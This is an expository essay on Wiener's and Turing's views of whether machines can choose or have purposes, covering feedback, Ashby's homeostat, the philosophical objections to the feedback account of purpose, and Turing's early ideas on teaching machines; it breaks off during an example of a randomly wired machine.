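# Norbert Wiener and Alan Turing on Whether Machines Could Choose

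## The question and the machines it was asked about

Between 1943 and 1964 two mathematicians, the American Norbert Wiener and the Englishman Alan Turing, argued that machines could pursue goals, learn, and do things their makers had not foreseen. Whether such a machine would be choosing is a separate question, which people were already debating in 1946, when nobody in Britain had a working general-purpose electronic computer.

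On 31 October 1946, Admiral Lord Mountbatten told the British Institution of Radio Engineers, of which he was president, that engineers were now designing machines to exercise "those hitherto human prerogatives of choice and judgement". The team designing a computer at the National Physical Laboratory, where Turing worked, had briefed him. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*, calls the speech the first public manifesto of machine intelligence that she knows of. The claim was narrower in context than it sounds. According to the Daily Mail's *Electric brain thinks for man* (1946), Mountbatten had just said that many mathematical problems, especially integral equations, require a discrimination that mathematicians acquire by experience, and that machinery could cover even this. His other example was a machine that might play "a rather mediocre game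 of chess".

Newspapers around the world reported the speech, several on the front page. Proudfoot has collected the reactions. One British paper feared "an aristocracy of super-minds", with everybody else reduced to pushing buttons and watching dials. The *Galveston Daily News* in Texas foresaw a world populated partly by "mechanical monsters", while *La Sentinelle* in Switzerland hoped for instant solutions to international conflicts. Within a week, the mathematician Douglas Hartree wrote to *The Times* to complain that the phrase "electronic brain" implied abilities the machine did not have.

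Sir Charles Darwin, the director of the National Physical Laboratory, was friendlier. Jones (2016), in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, describes the BBC talk of 9 November in which Darwin announced the planned machine, the Automatic Computing Engine or ACE. As an example of its powers, Darwin said it could take one course if the result of a calculation was greater than 7 and another if it was not. In a talk that December, Hartree allowed that a faculty of this kind gave a machine "a limited amount of judgement", but he still refused to call it a brain because the programmer had to settle every possible course in advance. Within six weeks, people had used "choice" and "judgement" to describe a comparison with the number 7, a mathematician's feel for equations, and something that might displace the human race.

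### Wiener, Turing and their meeting in 1947

Wiener (1894–1964) trained in philosophy as well as mathematics. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Norbert Wiener*, he studied under Bertrand Russell, G. H. Hardy and John Dewey, and worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1919 until he retired in 1960. He came to the question of machines and choice through anti-aircraft gunnery. He explains in *Cybernetics* (1948) that aeroplanes had become so fast that a gunner had to aim at where the plane would be when the shell arrived, so the gun's control apparatus had to forecast what the pilot would do. The pilot could not dodge with the freedom of a good poker player, which would have made the forecast nearly worthless. Too sharp a turn would knock him unconscious or break up the plane; his controls changed only the acceleration, which took time to change the plane's position;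 and under fire he would probably fall back on the pattern of his training. The apparatus could thus partly forecast a human decision, because the pilot had fewer courses open to him than one might think. The conditions of anti-aircraft fire turned out not to justify special apparatus for predicting curved flight, though the mathematics found other uses. The work also convinced Wiener and his partner, Julian Bigelow, that voluntary action depends on feedback, the use of an action's measured result to correct the next action. In 1947 Wiener and his colleagues named the whole study of control and communication in animals and machines "cybernetics", from the Greek for "steersman".

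Turing (1912–1954) came to machines from logic. In 1936 he was a research fellow at Cambridge, working on the German mathematician David Hilbert's question of whether there is a definite procedure for deciding if any given mathematical assertion is provable. To show that there is none, Turing had to define exactly what a procedure is, and he did so by imagining a very simple machine. In *The New Machine*, Numerico describes how he then did doctoral work at Princeton, worked on codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the war, and in 1945 joined the National Physical Laboratory at Teddington, where he took charge of the ACE. The biographical article *Alan Turing* notes that he had also learned during the war what high-speed digital electronics could do. He spent the academic year 1947–48 on leave at Cambridge and reported on it in *Intelligent Machinery*, a paper about machines that could learn.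 Darwin criticised the report severely. Turing moved to Manchester University instead of returning to Teddington.

Wiener and Turing met in 1947, when Wiener spent three weeks in England on his way to and from a mathematical conference at Nancy, in France. He visited the people building computers at Manchester and Teddington and had a chance, he writes, "above all to talk over the fundamental ideas of cybernetics with Mr. Turing". He received the invitation to Nancy in the spring but gives no date for the journey. At least part of the stay fell in June, because a letter from the neurologist Grey Walter, quoted on the web page *W. Grey Walter and Norbert Wiener*, mentions a visit from Wiener on 11 June. Wiener does not record what he and Turing said, or whether they met on his way to Nancy or on his way back. He dates the word "cybernetics" to that summer at the earliest, so they may well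 have discussed the subject before it had a name.

There was no computer at Teddington for them to look at. On 1 May the minister Herbert Morrison had told the House of Commons that the laboratory's electronic calculator was still at the planning stage (Hansard, 1947).

We can't conclude much from the conversation. Numerico finds that Wiener and Turing arrived at similar ideas around 1948, above all that logic alone would not produce the machine they wanted, but she thinks it unlikely that either took these ideas from the other. Turing wanted a machine that could do what people thought only human beings could do, while Wiener wanted machines that could communicate effectively with people, other machines and their surroundings.

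### How the machines worked

Turing's machine of 1936 existed only on paper. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, compares a man computing a number to a device with a finite number of internal conditions, or states. A tape divided into squares runs through the device, each square is either blank or carries one symbol, and the device scans one square at a time. In one step it can print or erase a symbol, shift the tape by one square, and change its state. One of his first examples prints the endless sequence 010101..., with a gap after each figure. It needs four states, numbered here from 1 to 4:

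| Present state | Symbol scanned | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | blank | move right | 3 |
| 3 | blank | print 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | blank | move right | 1 |

Such a table defines the machine completely. For each pair (*q*, *s*) of a state and a scanned symbol that can arise, it gives the symbol to print, the move to make and the new state *q*′. If the table has exactly one entry for each pair, the current state and scanned symbol determine what happens next. Such a machine goes through the same steps whenever it starts from the same state with the same tape.

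The table can be written as a string of letters. In Turing's code the first line of the table above becomes DADDCRDAA, where DA stands for state 1, D for a blank, DC for the figure 0, R for a move to the right and DAA for state 2. Joining the lines with semicolons gives a complete description of the machine as text that another machine can scan. Turing then designed a single machine, the universal machine, to read such a text and imitate the machine it describes. The universal machine keeps a record on its tape of the other machine's state and tape. It searches the text for the line that fits, carries out what the line prescribes, updates the record, and begins again. Searching and copying are fixed routines that do not vary with the text, so one finite table is enough to run them all. A universal machine can therefore imitate any other calculating machine when given a description of it.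 The imitation is slower, since one step of the original takes many steps to reproduce, but it prints the same figures in the same order.

"Any other calculating machine" here means any machine whose operation can be described by a table of this kind. Turing argued that these simple operations include all those a person uses to compute a number, though he did not present this claim as a theorem.

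A stored-program computer is an electronic machine on similar lines. Its memory holds both instructions and numbers as patterns of binary digits (0s and 1s). The control circuits fetch an instruction, carry it out and move to the next one, unless the instruction specifies a different one. Darwin's example would be roughly this instruction: if the number in location 5 is greater than 7, go to instruction 20; otherwise go to instruction 12. An operator can give the machine a new task by loading new instructions, without changing the wiring. Since instructions are stored in the same way as numbers, the machine can also alter them as it runs, which mattered a good deal to Turing when he later thought about teaching a machine.

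The complete state of such a computer consists of everything in its memory and its current place in the program. That state and any input from outside (a number on a punched card, say) determine the next state. This is also true when the machine reaches the instruction about the number 7. The instruction allows two courses, but the contents of location 5 have already determined which one the machine will take.

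Unlike the universal machine, whose tape can always be made longer, the real machines had a limited memory. In *Intelligent Machinery* Turing gave the capacity of the machine then running at Manchester as about 1,100 binary digits, and that of the ACE as planned as 60,000. At eight digits to a letter, the Manchester machine could have held about two lines of print and the ACE three or four pages. Yet 1,100 binary digits can be set in 2<sup>1,100</sup> different ways, a number with 332 figures, so even the small machine had far more possible states than anyone could list. Jones dates the larger Manchester prototype and Cambridge's EDSAC to the spring of 1949, and the completed ACE to late 1951. Much of what Wiener and Turing wrote about machine decisions therefore concerned machines that they could describe in detail but that were not yet running.

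### Choice machines

Turing had already used the word "choice" in a technical sense in 1936. He called a machine automatic if its state and the scanned symbol determined every step. A "choice machine" has a table that leaves some steps open, and when it reaches one of these, it "cannot go on until some arbitrary choice has been made by an external operator". He had in mind using machines for axiomatic systems, where the rules of proof typically permit several next lines and do not specify which to write. He then put choice machines aside and worked with automatic ones for the rest of the paper.

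Despite its name, a choice machine stops whenever a choice is needed, and something outside it must make the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes this outside party as a "device or operator", so a rolled die could do the job as well as a person could. In Turing's 1936 scheme, then, a machine's steps are either all fixed, or some are left open and the machine cannot settle them itself. For a machine to make the choice, either the source of the choice would have to move inside it, or people would have to agree that a step can be both fixed and chosen.

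### What "choose" can mean

Suppose a cashier hands a shopper too much change, and the shopper notices and gives the extra money back. In the weakest sense, she has chosen simply because she could have kept the money or returned it, and she did one of the two. This kind of choice is called selection, which means picking one of several open alternatives by a rule or by chance, such as by tossing a coin.

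We usually mean more than that. If her mother had told her to return the money, we might well give the mother the credit. In this stronger sense, which we can call origination, the shopper chose if the action started with her and can't simply be attributed to whoever instructed her or brought her up. Origination is a matter of degree in ordinary life, and people disagree about where to draw the line, since everyone has had an upbringing.

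Finally, she did the right thing, and if she had kept the money, we could have asked her to justify it. A moral choice is a decision that can be judged right or wrong, and for which whoever makes it can be held accountable. It differs from origination, because a four-year-old might pocket the coins on his own initiative, but we would not hold him accountable as we would an adult.

Mountbatten's phrase and the headlines do not distinguish between these senses. Darwin's machine, with its test for numbers greater than 7, plainly selects. Wiener also used the language of choice in this sense. He defined the unit of information as the amount transmitted by a single decision between equally probable alternatives, and he compared the firing of a nerve cell to the "single choice" that determines a binary digit. This usage does not show whether a machine can originate anything, let alone whether it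 can be blamed.

Determinism is the thesis that earlier states of the world, together with the laws of nature, fix every later state. It applies to everything, including the shopper. An automatic machine follows fixed steps because of its design, and would do so even if determinism were false. Compatibilism is the view that an action can be both determined and free. A compatibilist can accept that the shopper's past made it certain that she would return the money and still hold that she returned it freely, perhaps because she acted on her own reasons and nobody forced her. Someone who rejects compatibilism has to say that she was free only if her past left open whether she would return the money.

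People have disagreed about whether machines could choose. Wiener thought that a machine governed by feedback could pursue a goal. He also thought that a machine that learned could go beyond what its maker foresaw, but that people remained responsible for what they had it do. Turing thought that a simple "child machine" could be taught to make decisions of its own. An objection that goes back to Ada Lovelace's 1843 writing on a mechanical computer is that a machine only carries out the orders people give it. Some philosophers replied to Wiener that a machine has no purposes, and that those we see in it belong to its designer or user. Others have accepted that a computer can decide but denied that it can ever choose. Proudfoot reads Turing as holding that whether something has intelligence or free will depends partly on how it seems to a suitable observer.

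## Wiener's account of purpose as feedback, and whether it is purpose at all

Wiener first argued that machines could have purposes in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a seven-page article he wrote with Bigelow, his partner in the anti-aircraft work, and Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist at Harvard Medical School. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, treats the article as central to the foundation of the field. The article is about teleology, the explanation of things by the ends they serve, as when we say that a heart beats in order to move blood. Scientists had become wary of teleology because it seemed to make a later end the cause of the steps leading up to it. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) agreed that backward causation should be rejected, but thought that scientists had discarded the useful idea of purpose with it. They wanted a definition of purpose that would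 fit both animals and machines.

### Which behaviour counts as purposeful

Rosenblueth and colleagues took an approach they called behaviouristic, which ignores an object's internal structure and records only how the object and its surroundings affect each other. They defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. They saw that this covers nearly everything that happens, so they narrowed it in steps, each time dividing the remaining behaviour in two and keeping the half that interested them.

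| Division | What puts behaviour in the class they kept | Example | Example of what they set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | The object supplies the energy for what it does | A cat running | A bird soaring on the wind |
| Purposeful or random | One may interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal | A man lifting a glass to drink | A roulette wheel |
| With or without feedback | Signals from the goal alter the behaviour on the way | A target-seeking torpedo | A snake striking at a frog |
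| Predictive or not | The object heads for where the goal will be | A cat chasing a mouse | An amoeba following a source |

Predictive behaviour is ranked in orders by how many paths the agent has to foresee. A cat chasing a mouse has to foresee only the mouse's path, which is first-order prediction. Someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone, which is second-order prediction. Shooting with a bow or a sling takes a higher order still. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow guessed that this ability might explain part of the gap between people and other mammals, since a rat or a dog probably cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction.

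Rosenblueth and colleagues defined a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. When a torpedo hits a ship, for example, the two are in the same place at the same time. Not every machine has a goal in this sense. A clock serves a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it is not heading for any final condition. A gun's owner can aim it at a target or fire it at random, so hitting a target is not intrinsic to the way a gun works. But a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism picks up signals from the ship and turns when the ship turns. Rosenblueth and colleagues called such machines "intrinsically purposeful".

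They admitted that the words "may be interpreted" were vague, and even that this vagueness left the definition "operationally largely meaningless". They defended the idea of purpose by appealing to voluntary action. When we decide to drink from a glass, we select a purpose and the movement follows automatically, without our ordering particular muscles to contract by particular amounts. They thought physiologists had failed to explain voluntary movement by stimulating the brain's motor cortex because the current triggered the pathways leading to the muscles but not a purpose.

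This divides a voluntary act into selecting a purpose and carrying it out. The article uses feedback to explain how an agent carries out a purpose, but it does not explain how the agent selects one, which is the part that most resembles choosing.

The word "intrinsic" also causes trouble. One of their examples of purposeful behaviour without feedback is a machine that someone has set to strike a luminous object, although it cannot detect light. It is hard to see why this machine is purposeful and a well-aimed gun is not, since a person aimed both. Elsewhere in the article they wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need signals from the goal at some time. By that rule the torpedo counts as purposeful, and so does the snake, which saw the frog before it struck, but the gun and their own blind machine do not. The clearest version of their view is therefore the narrow one,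 which reserves the word "teleological" for behaviour in which the object's remaining distance from its goal controls what it does next.

On this account, nothing needs to act backwards in time. The torpedo turns because of its current error, while the collision still lies in the future. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow pointed out that teleology in this sense is compatible with determinism. Its opposite is behaviour that is not controlled by error.

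### Correcting an error

Suppose a steering machine is 8 degrees off its target and at each step corrects a fraction *k* of its current error. An error of *e* then becomes (1 − *k*)*e* after one step.

| *k* | Successive errors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | The machine closes in from one side |
| 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 | It overshoots every time, but by less and less |
| 2.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 | It overshoots by more and more |

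The machine with *k* = 1.5 does exactly as well as the one with *k* = 0.5, though it looks clumsier, because their errors are the same size at every step. The machine gets ever closer to its target whenever *k* is between 0 and 2. When *k* is 1 it arrives in a single step, and when *k* is 2 it swings between 8 and −8 for ever. If *k* is below 0, the machine adds to its error, which is positive feedback. With *k* = −0.5, for example, the errors run 8, 12, 18.

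At *k* = 2.5 every correction is in the right direction but too large, so the machine gets further from its target each time. A machine can therefore have everything it needs to pursue a goal, respond to every error, and never reach the goal.

If the target moves 3 degrees further away at each step, the machine with *k* = 0.5 never catches up. Its errors are 8, 7, 6.5, 6.25 and so on, settling at about 6 degrees, where each correction of 3 degrees only matches the target's movement. The machine could close the gap by adding the target's expected 3 degrees of movement to each correction. The cat does something similar when it runs towards where the mouse is going to be.

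Delay is more dangerous. Nerves and motors take time to respond, so a correction may be based on an error that is out of date. Suppose the machine has been 8 degrees off for a while, and each correction now depends on the previous error instead of the present one. With *k* = 1.5, which was safe before, the errors become −4, −16, −10, 14 and 29. At the second step the machine has passed its target but is still correcting for the old error of 8, so it moves further away. With this delay, *k* has to stay below 1. The article describes the same effect in engineers' terms, as feedback that turns positive for certain frequencies of oscillation when there isn't enough damping.

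Rosenblueth and colleagues compared such a machine with patients who have damage to the cerebellum. These patients show no obvious disturbance at rest, but when one of them tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets nearer, and the water spills. The authors suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

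The comparison is stronger because the engineers described the symptom before they knew that the condition existed. Wiener recalls in *Cybernetics* that he and Bigelow knew from engineering that excessive feedback produces swings of this kind, and asked Rosenblueth whether any patient showed them. Rosenblueth replied at once that there was such a condition, called purpose tremor, and that doctors associated it with injury to the cerebellum. Wiener also describes a patient with the opposite trouble, whose syphilis has destroyed the nerves that carry information about the position of his legs. The man is not paralysed, but he has to watch his feet as he walks and falls over if blindfolded, because his eyes supply the feedback that his legs no longer give him.

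These cases are good evidence that feedback governs voluntary movement, but weaker evidence that feedback is all there is to purpose. The patient with the tremor means to drink whether or not water reaches his mouth, and we know this because he has agreed to try. An observer who saw only the series 8, −12, 18, −27 could reasonably suspect that the machine was aiming at 0, since it reverses direction each time it passes 0. But he could not rule out that someone had built it to swing wildly.

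### Ashby's homeostat

A torpedo's maker decides what it will seek and how strongly it will correct its course. The homeostat, a machine built by the English psychiatrist Ross Ashby in 1948, had to find a way to correct itself.

Ashby's homeostat consists of four linked units. Each has a pivoted magnet whose position controls the current that the unit sends to the other three and back to itself. These currents move the magnets, so a push on one magnet moves all the others, and their movements affect the first one again. Depending on the strength and direction of the connections, the magnets either settle near the middle or swing out to their limits.

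Ashby left many of these connections to chance. He fitted each unit with a 25-position switch and took the electrical values for the positions from a table of random numbers. When a magnet swings past its limit, a relay moves that unit's switch to a new position, which changes the connections. If the magnet is still outside its limit a few seconds later, the switch moves again. The switching stops once all four magnets stay within their limits. The four switches have 25<sup>4</sup>, or 390,625, possible combinations.

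To illustrate the principle, suppose the steering machine starts with *k* = 2.5 and has a limit of 20 degrees. Its errors run 8, −12, 18, −27. The last is past the limit, so the machine draws a new *k* at random. If it draws 3, the next error is 54, and it has to draw again. If it then draws 0.9, the errors shrink to 5.4 and 0.54, both within the limit, and it stops drawing. The homeostat does this with many connections at once, each affecting the others. Ashby could reverse a connection by hand, so that what had been a correction now made matters worse, and the homeostat would settle down again after some random switching. He called such a system "ultrastable".

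Wiener was delighted with Ashby's idea of a random mechanism that seeks its own purpose. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, his book on cybernetics for general readers, he ranked it among the great philosophical contributions of the day. People can build purposes into machines, he wrote, but a machine designed to avoid breaking down will usually "look for purposes which it can fulfill".

Whether the homeostat found a purpose depends on which feature of it we call the purpose. Ashby set the limits and wired the relays so that the machine would start switching when a magnet crossed a limit, but he did not decide which of the 390,625 combinations it would adopt. In the terms of the 1943 article, the goal is to stay within the limits. Ashby built in that goal, and the machine found a means to it.

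Wiener could reply that many human purposes are of this kind. A man needs to earn a living and becomes a plumber. He never chose to need money, but we still say that becoming a plumber was his purpose and that he found it himself. This is a fair point, and it means the homeostat originates a small part of its purpose, since it arrives at an arrangement that its builder did not specify. The part is small because the homeostat keeps the first arrangement that works and cannot compare two workable arrangements and prefer one, as the man might prefer plumbing to roofing.

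### Taylor's objections

Drawing conclusions from Ashby's machine about where a purpose comes from requires assuming that a machine governed by feedback can have one. The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked that assumption in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He took the 1943 article seriously because cybernetics had since become famous and Wiener had described the article as a programme for a large body of research.

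Taylor first objected that the definitions were too broad. If behaviour is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, he noted, then a static object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. The term "correlation", on which the definition of a goal depends, was also too broad. Rosenblueth and colleagues had used it once without defining it, and in ordinary English two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation.

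Suppose a driver jumps out of a lorry with the engine running, and the lorry rolls across a yard, hits a wall and stops. Its behaviour is active, because it supplies its own energy, and it ends in a definite spatial relation to the wall. Under the definition, whether it had a purpose depends on whether we may interpret its behaviour as directed to the wall. If any interpretation is allowed, the lorry had a purpose, and so has almost anything that moves under its own power and ends up somewhere. If only correct interpretations count, we need to know what makes one correct, which the definition was supposed to tell us.

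Wiener's account survives the lorry example because no signals from the wall steered the lorry. But Taylor's restatement of negative feedback suggests another problem. In his wording, an object is controlled by negative feedback when the effects of its behaviour act back on it to oppose whatever it is doing. A fire in a sealed room fits this description, even though nobody supposes it is trying to go out. The more fiercely it burns, the faster it uses up the oxygen, which damps it down.

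Later philosophers tried to state the test more carefully, and Bedau reviewed their attempts in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. A common proposal was that a system has a goal if it can reach a certain state from many starting points and returns to it after disturbances. The mechanism that keeps the water content of a mammal's blood near 90 per cent passes this test, but so does a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after any push. A stricter test could require at least two independent forces that restore the state. The kidneys and muscles, which together control the water in the blood, still pass, but so does a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath, since both gravity and the magnet pull the bob back. Adding a requirement that the forces work in coordination excludes the pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, because each responds only to the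 water in the blood and not to the other.

The marble and the pendulum move on energy that something else has given them, so Rosenblueth and colleagues would have classed them as passive at the first division. Neither directly refutes the 1943 article. The fire does burn its own fuel, but the article's best answer is that the fire does not respond to any distance between itself and a goal. Bedau concludes more generally that these attempts fail because they try to describe goals without saying that anything is good. His argument about faulty systems shows why this might be so. A torpedo that leaves the factory with its steering wires crossed will persistently turn away from every ship. Going by behaviour alone, we would have to say that its purpose is to avoid ships. Instead we say that it is broken, and in saying so we rely on what its makers wanted from it.

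Taylor's other main objection was that people seek things that do not exist. Explorers spent years looking for El Dorado, the city of gold. Because there was no such city, no signals from it could reach them, they could not end up in any relation to it in space or time, and no remaining distance to it could correct their course. They were still acting with a purpose, which would be impossible if all purposeful behaviour aimed at a relation with some actual object or event.

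A defender of Wiener can say that the explorers carried a description of the city and went on searching until what they saw matched it. A machine could likewise store a description of a ship, circle in an empty sea, and turn towards the first thing that fits. This is a good answer, but it abandons part of the 1943 account, because it places the goal inside the searcher and the behaviouristic method was supposed to ignore what is inside. An observer who watched only the circling could not tell whether the machine was looking for a ship or a whale, or was circling because its rudder had jammed.

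### The reply and the rejoinder

*Philosophy of Science* printed Taylor's paper, the reply and his rejoinder one after another in its October 1950 issue. Rosenblueth and Wiener wrote the reply, *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, without Bigelow. They listed Taylor's criticisms and wrote that there was "little, if anything, in our paper to which he does not emphatically object". They also complained that Taylor had not said what he meant by purpose.

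Rosenblueth and Wiener mainly argued that if purpose is to have any meaning in science, an observer must be able to recognise it from the act, without speculating about the nature of whatever performs the act. *The Things We Do*, a later book on feedback and behaviour, quotes their example of a car following a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether it had a human driver or mechanical sense organs and controls. They explained that they had used the same words for people and machines to stress that the two do not differ as objects of scientific inquiry.

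The example is persuasive as far as it goes, because the man on the road has every reason to treat the two cars alike. If he dodges left, both will turn left, and he can test this without knowing anything about the driver. The example also provides a way to check an interpretation by experiment, which the original definition lacked. An observer can move the supposed goal and see whether the behaviour changes to suit. The runaway lorry fails this test because it will keep going straight if someone takes the wall away.

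Taylor conceded that the reply had cleared up some difficulties and that he should have given his own account. He did not agree that the omission had weakened his criticisms. He now wrote that to act with a purpose, an agent must desire something in the future, believe that a certain way of behaving will help bring it about, and behave in that way. He also noted that feedback was not new to this debate. Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed virtually the same thesis in 1917, with the thermostat and the governor of a steam engine among his examples.

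This account easily explains the search for El Dorado, because people can desire a city that does not exist and believe that a certain river leads to it. It also explains why, as Taylor remarked, agents need not infer their own purposes from their own behaviour, a fact that an observer's definition leaves out. A shopper who means to give back the extra change knows what she is going to do before she moves.

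Taylor made a concession, however, that weakens his case against machines. He did not want to deny purposes to people who act without thinking, so he allowed that people can have beliefs and desires they are not aware of. If a man sits down and the chair collapses, we may say that he believed it would hold him, even though he had never thought about the chair. But if a belief need not be a conscious thought, a torpedo might also believe that the ship is to its left, since it has an internal state that depends on the ship's position and makes it turn left. Because the man is not conscious of his belief, Taylor needs some other reason for calling the man's state a belief and the torpedo's a mere signal.

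### Jonas and having something at stake

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas offered a reason of that kind in *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953). He argued that Wiener and his colleagues had confused serving a purpose with having one. In their account, an agent senses its surroundings and moves, and feedback connects the two. Jonas thought this left out an animal's needs. An animal has to keep taking in food and air to go on existing, and because it can fail, the result matters to it. A machine exists whether it is running or switched off, and nothing is at stake for it either way.

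The torpedo is an especially good example because it blows itself up when it succeeds, and it has nothing to gain or lose whether it hits or misses. The sinking matters to the navy that fired the torpedo and to the sailors on the target ship, and on Jonas's view the purpose belongs to the navy.

Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, traces the distinction to Aristotle and Kant, who thought that an artefact such as a knife gets its purpose from its maker or user, while living things have purposes of their own. He argues that cybernetics went wrong by modelling the purposes of organisms on those of artefacts. In his view, a goal must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it, so we have to understand agents before we can explain what artefacts are for.

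Jonas's argument explains why we are reluctant to credit the torpedo with a purpose, but it is less successful as proof that no machine could have one. We can imagine a machine that falls apart unless it finds its own fuel and renews its own parts. Jonas might answer that such a machine would resemble an organism in the respect that matters, but then his objection would apply only to the machines of 1953. Rosenblueth and colleagues had already allowed for something like this when they remarked that the ultimate model of a cat is another cat, whether born or synthesised in a laboratory. A synthetic cat would need to eat, just as the imagined machine would need fuel.

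Purpose may also not require that survival be at stake. A woman doing a crossword puzzle wants to finish it, though she will live just as long if she doesn't, and a man on hunger strike pursues his purpose by refusing food. These people surely care about the result, but then caring explains their purpose and metabolism does not. Jonas needs to show that only something with a body to keep alive can come to care about anything. Caring plausibly began with the need to stay alive, but the crossword and the hunger strike show that people can also care about things that do not help them survive.

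### What feedback contributes to choice

Feedback does let a machine select actions that serve a goal. At each step the torpedo can turn left or right, and the error determines which way it turns. This is more than Darwin's machine did when it compared a number with 7, because the result of each turn affects the next one. Taylor and Jonas could accept all of this, since they were disputing the word "purpose", not the steering. By 1961, in the preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener could treat the role of feedback in both engineering and biology as well established.

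In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener calls "life", "purpose" and "soul" grossly inadequate for precise scientific thinking. If having a purpose means following a moving target, the torpedo has one, and an experiment can prove it. If it means wanting something, the experiment leaves the question open, because a thing can track a target without wanting to reach it. Rosenblueth and Wiener were entitled to use the word in the first sense, but not to conclude that the second has no use. They rely on the second sense in their own article when they describe a man who decides to take a drink.

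Feedback contributes much less to origination. *The Things We Do* finds that the early writers on feedback did not make clear where such a system's purpose comes from, and notes that "purpose" appears in the index to *Cybernetics* only in the entry for purpose tremor. The torpedo's purpose comes from the engineers who decided that it should seek ships and the crew who decided to fire it at a particular ship. Like the man's arm when he lifts the glass, the torpedo carries out a decision it did not make. The homeostat goes a little further, because its builder did not pick the arrangement it settles on, but he still decided what would count as settling.

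Rosenblueth and Wiener's example of the car on the road illustrates moral choice better than they intended. We can predict the car's path without knowing who or what is steering, but the police need to know. They can ask a human driver why he didn't brake, and he could have braked, because he could consider that the man in front of him would die. The mechanism responds only to its distance from the man. An engineer could add a device that stops the car whenever a person is in the way, but then the engineer has made the decision. When the mechanical car runs somebody down, the police will look for whoever built it or set it going. Wiener, who later warned people to be careful what purposes they put into their machines, would have agreed.

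## Turing's plan for teaching a machine until it made its own decisions

Turing thought that Ashby did not need to build a special machine. *The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004) includes a letter, probably from 1946, in which Turing told Ashby that he was more interested in modelling the brain than in the practical uses of computing. Ashby had in mind a machine that would try variations in its behaviour and accept or reject them. Turing replied that the ACE could do this without changing its design. It could imitate any other machine from a description, so it could imitate a brain whose nerve connections grew and changed, and only the data in its memory would change.

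Turing admitted that the ACE would at first be "entirely uncritical when anything goes wrong" and would show nothing that people could call originality. But he attributed this to how people planned to use the machine, which its construction did not require. Over the next five years he developed the alternative of teaching it.

### Instructions that change

Turing described the idea in public on 20 February 1947, in a lecture on the ACE to the London Mathematical Society. Copeland knows of no earlier public lecture that mentions computer intelligence. Turing agreed that people meant to treat the new machines as slaves, giving them only jobs that someone had thought out in detail. He then asked his audience to imagine a machine whose initial instructions could modify themselves "if good reason arose". After a while the instructions might have "altered out of all recognition", but the machine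 might still be doing worthwhile calculations, perhaps even getting the results its users had originally wanted much more efficiently. Turing compared it to a pupil who had learned well from his master and then gone much further through his own efforts. He felt that people would then have to regard the machine as showing intelligence.

However, a machine can alter its instructions without learning anything, as another example from the lecture shows. To divide by 4, the ACE would first work out 1/4 by improving a guess. If the guess is 0.2, multiplying it by 4 gives 0.8, which is 0.2 short of 1. The machine multiplies the guess by this shortfall and adds the result, 0.04, to the guess. The new guess is 0.24, with a shortfall of 0.04, and the next is 0.2496, with a shortfall of 0.0016. To end this loop, the machine can calculate a number that is 0 while the shortfall is too big and 1 once it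 is small enough, and add that number to the instruction at the end of the loop. Adding 1 turns the instruction into a different one, which takes the machine out of the loop. The machine has changed its own program, but the programmer planned the change and knew exactly what would cause it.

Turing told the mathematicians that he wanted a machine that could learn from experience. He said that letting a machine alter its instructions provided the mechanism, but that this "does not get us very far". The difficulty is in the words "if good reason arose", because something has to determine what counts as a good reason, and Turing only hinted at what that would be. He pointed out that human mathematicians have had a long training, and that even so no man adds very much to the body of knowledge. He thought it would be unfair to expect more of a machine, and that it should have contact with human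 beings so that it could adapt to their standards.

### Machines wired at random

By the summer of 1948, when he wrote *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing had designs for machines that someone might teach. He had considered replacing a man piece by piece with cameras, microphones, wheels and an electronic brain. He thought this was probably the sure way to make a thinking machine, but far too slow. The machine would have to roam the countryside to learn for itself, which would endanger ordinary citizens, and it would still have no experience of food, sex or sport. He preferred to start with a brain that had hardly any body and try it on games, languages, cryptography and mathematics.

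Turing modelled his machine on a baby's cortex. He argued that French and English people speak different languages because the same parts of their brains have had different training, not because different parts have developed. He therefore supposed that much of the cortex has no settled function at birth. He thought a wolf born with a human cortex would probably get no benefit from it, unless its pack could already talk and so had something to teach it.

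Turing called a machine wired largely at random an unorganised machine. His example has five identical units, each in state 0 or state 1. Each unit takes its inputs from two units picked at random, one of which can be the unit itself. At every moment, a unit becomes 0 if both its inputs were 1 at the previous moment, and otherwise it becomes 1.

| Unit | Inputs from units | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 | Moment 5 | Moment 6 |
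|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 and 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At moment 1, for example, both inputs to unit 5 (units 2 and 5) are in state 1, so unit 5 changes to 0. The other units each have at least one input in state 0, so they are all in state 1 at moment 2.

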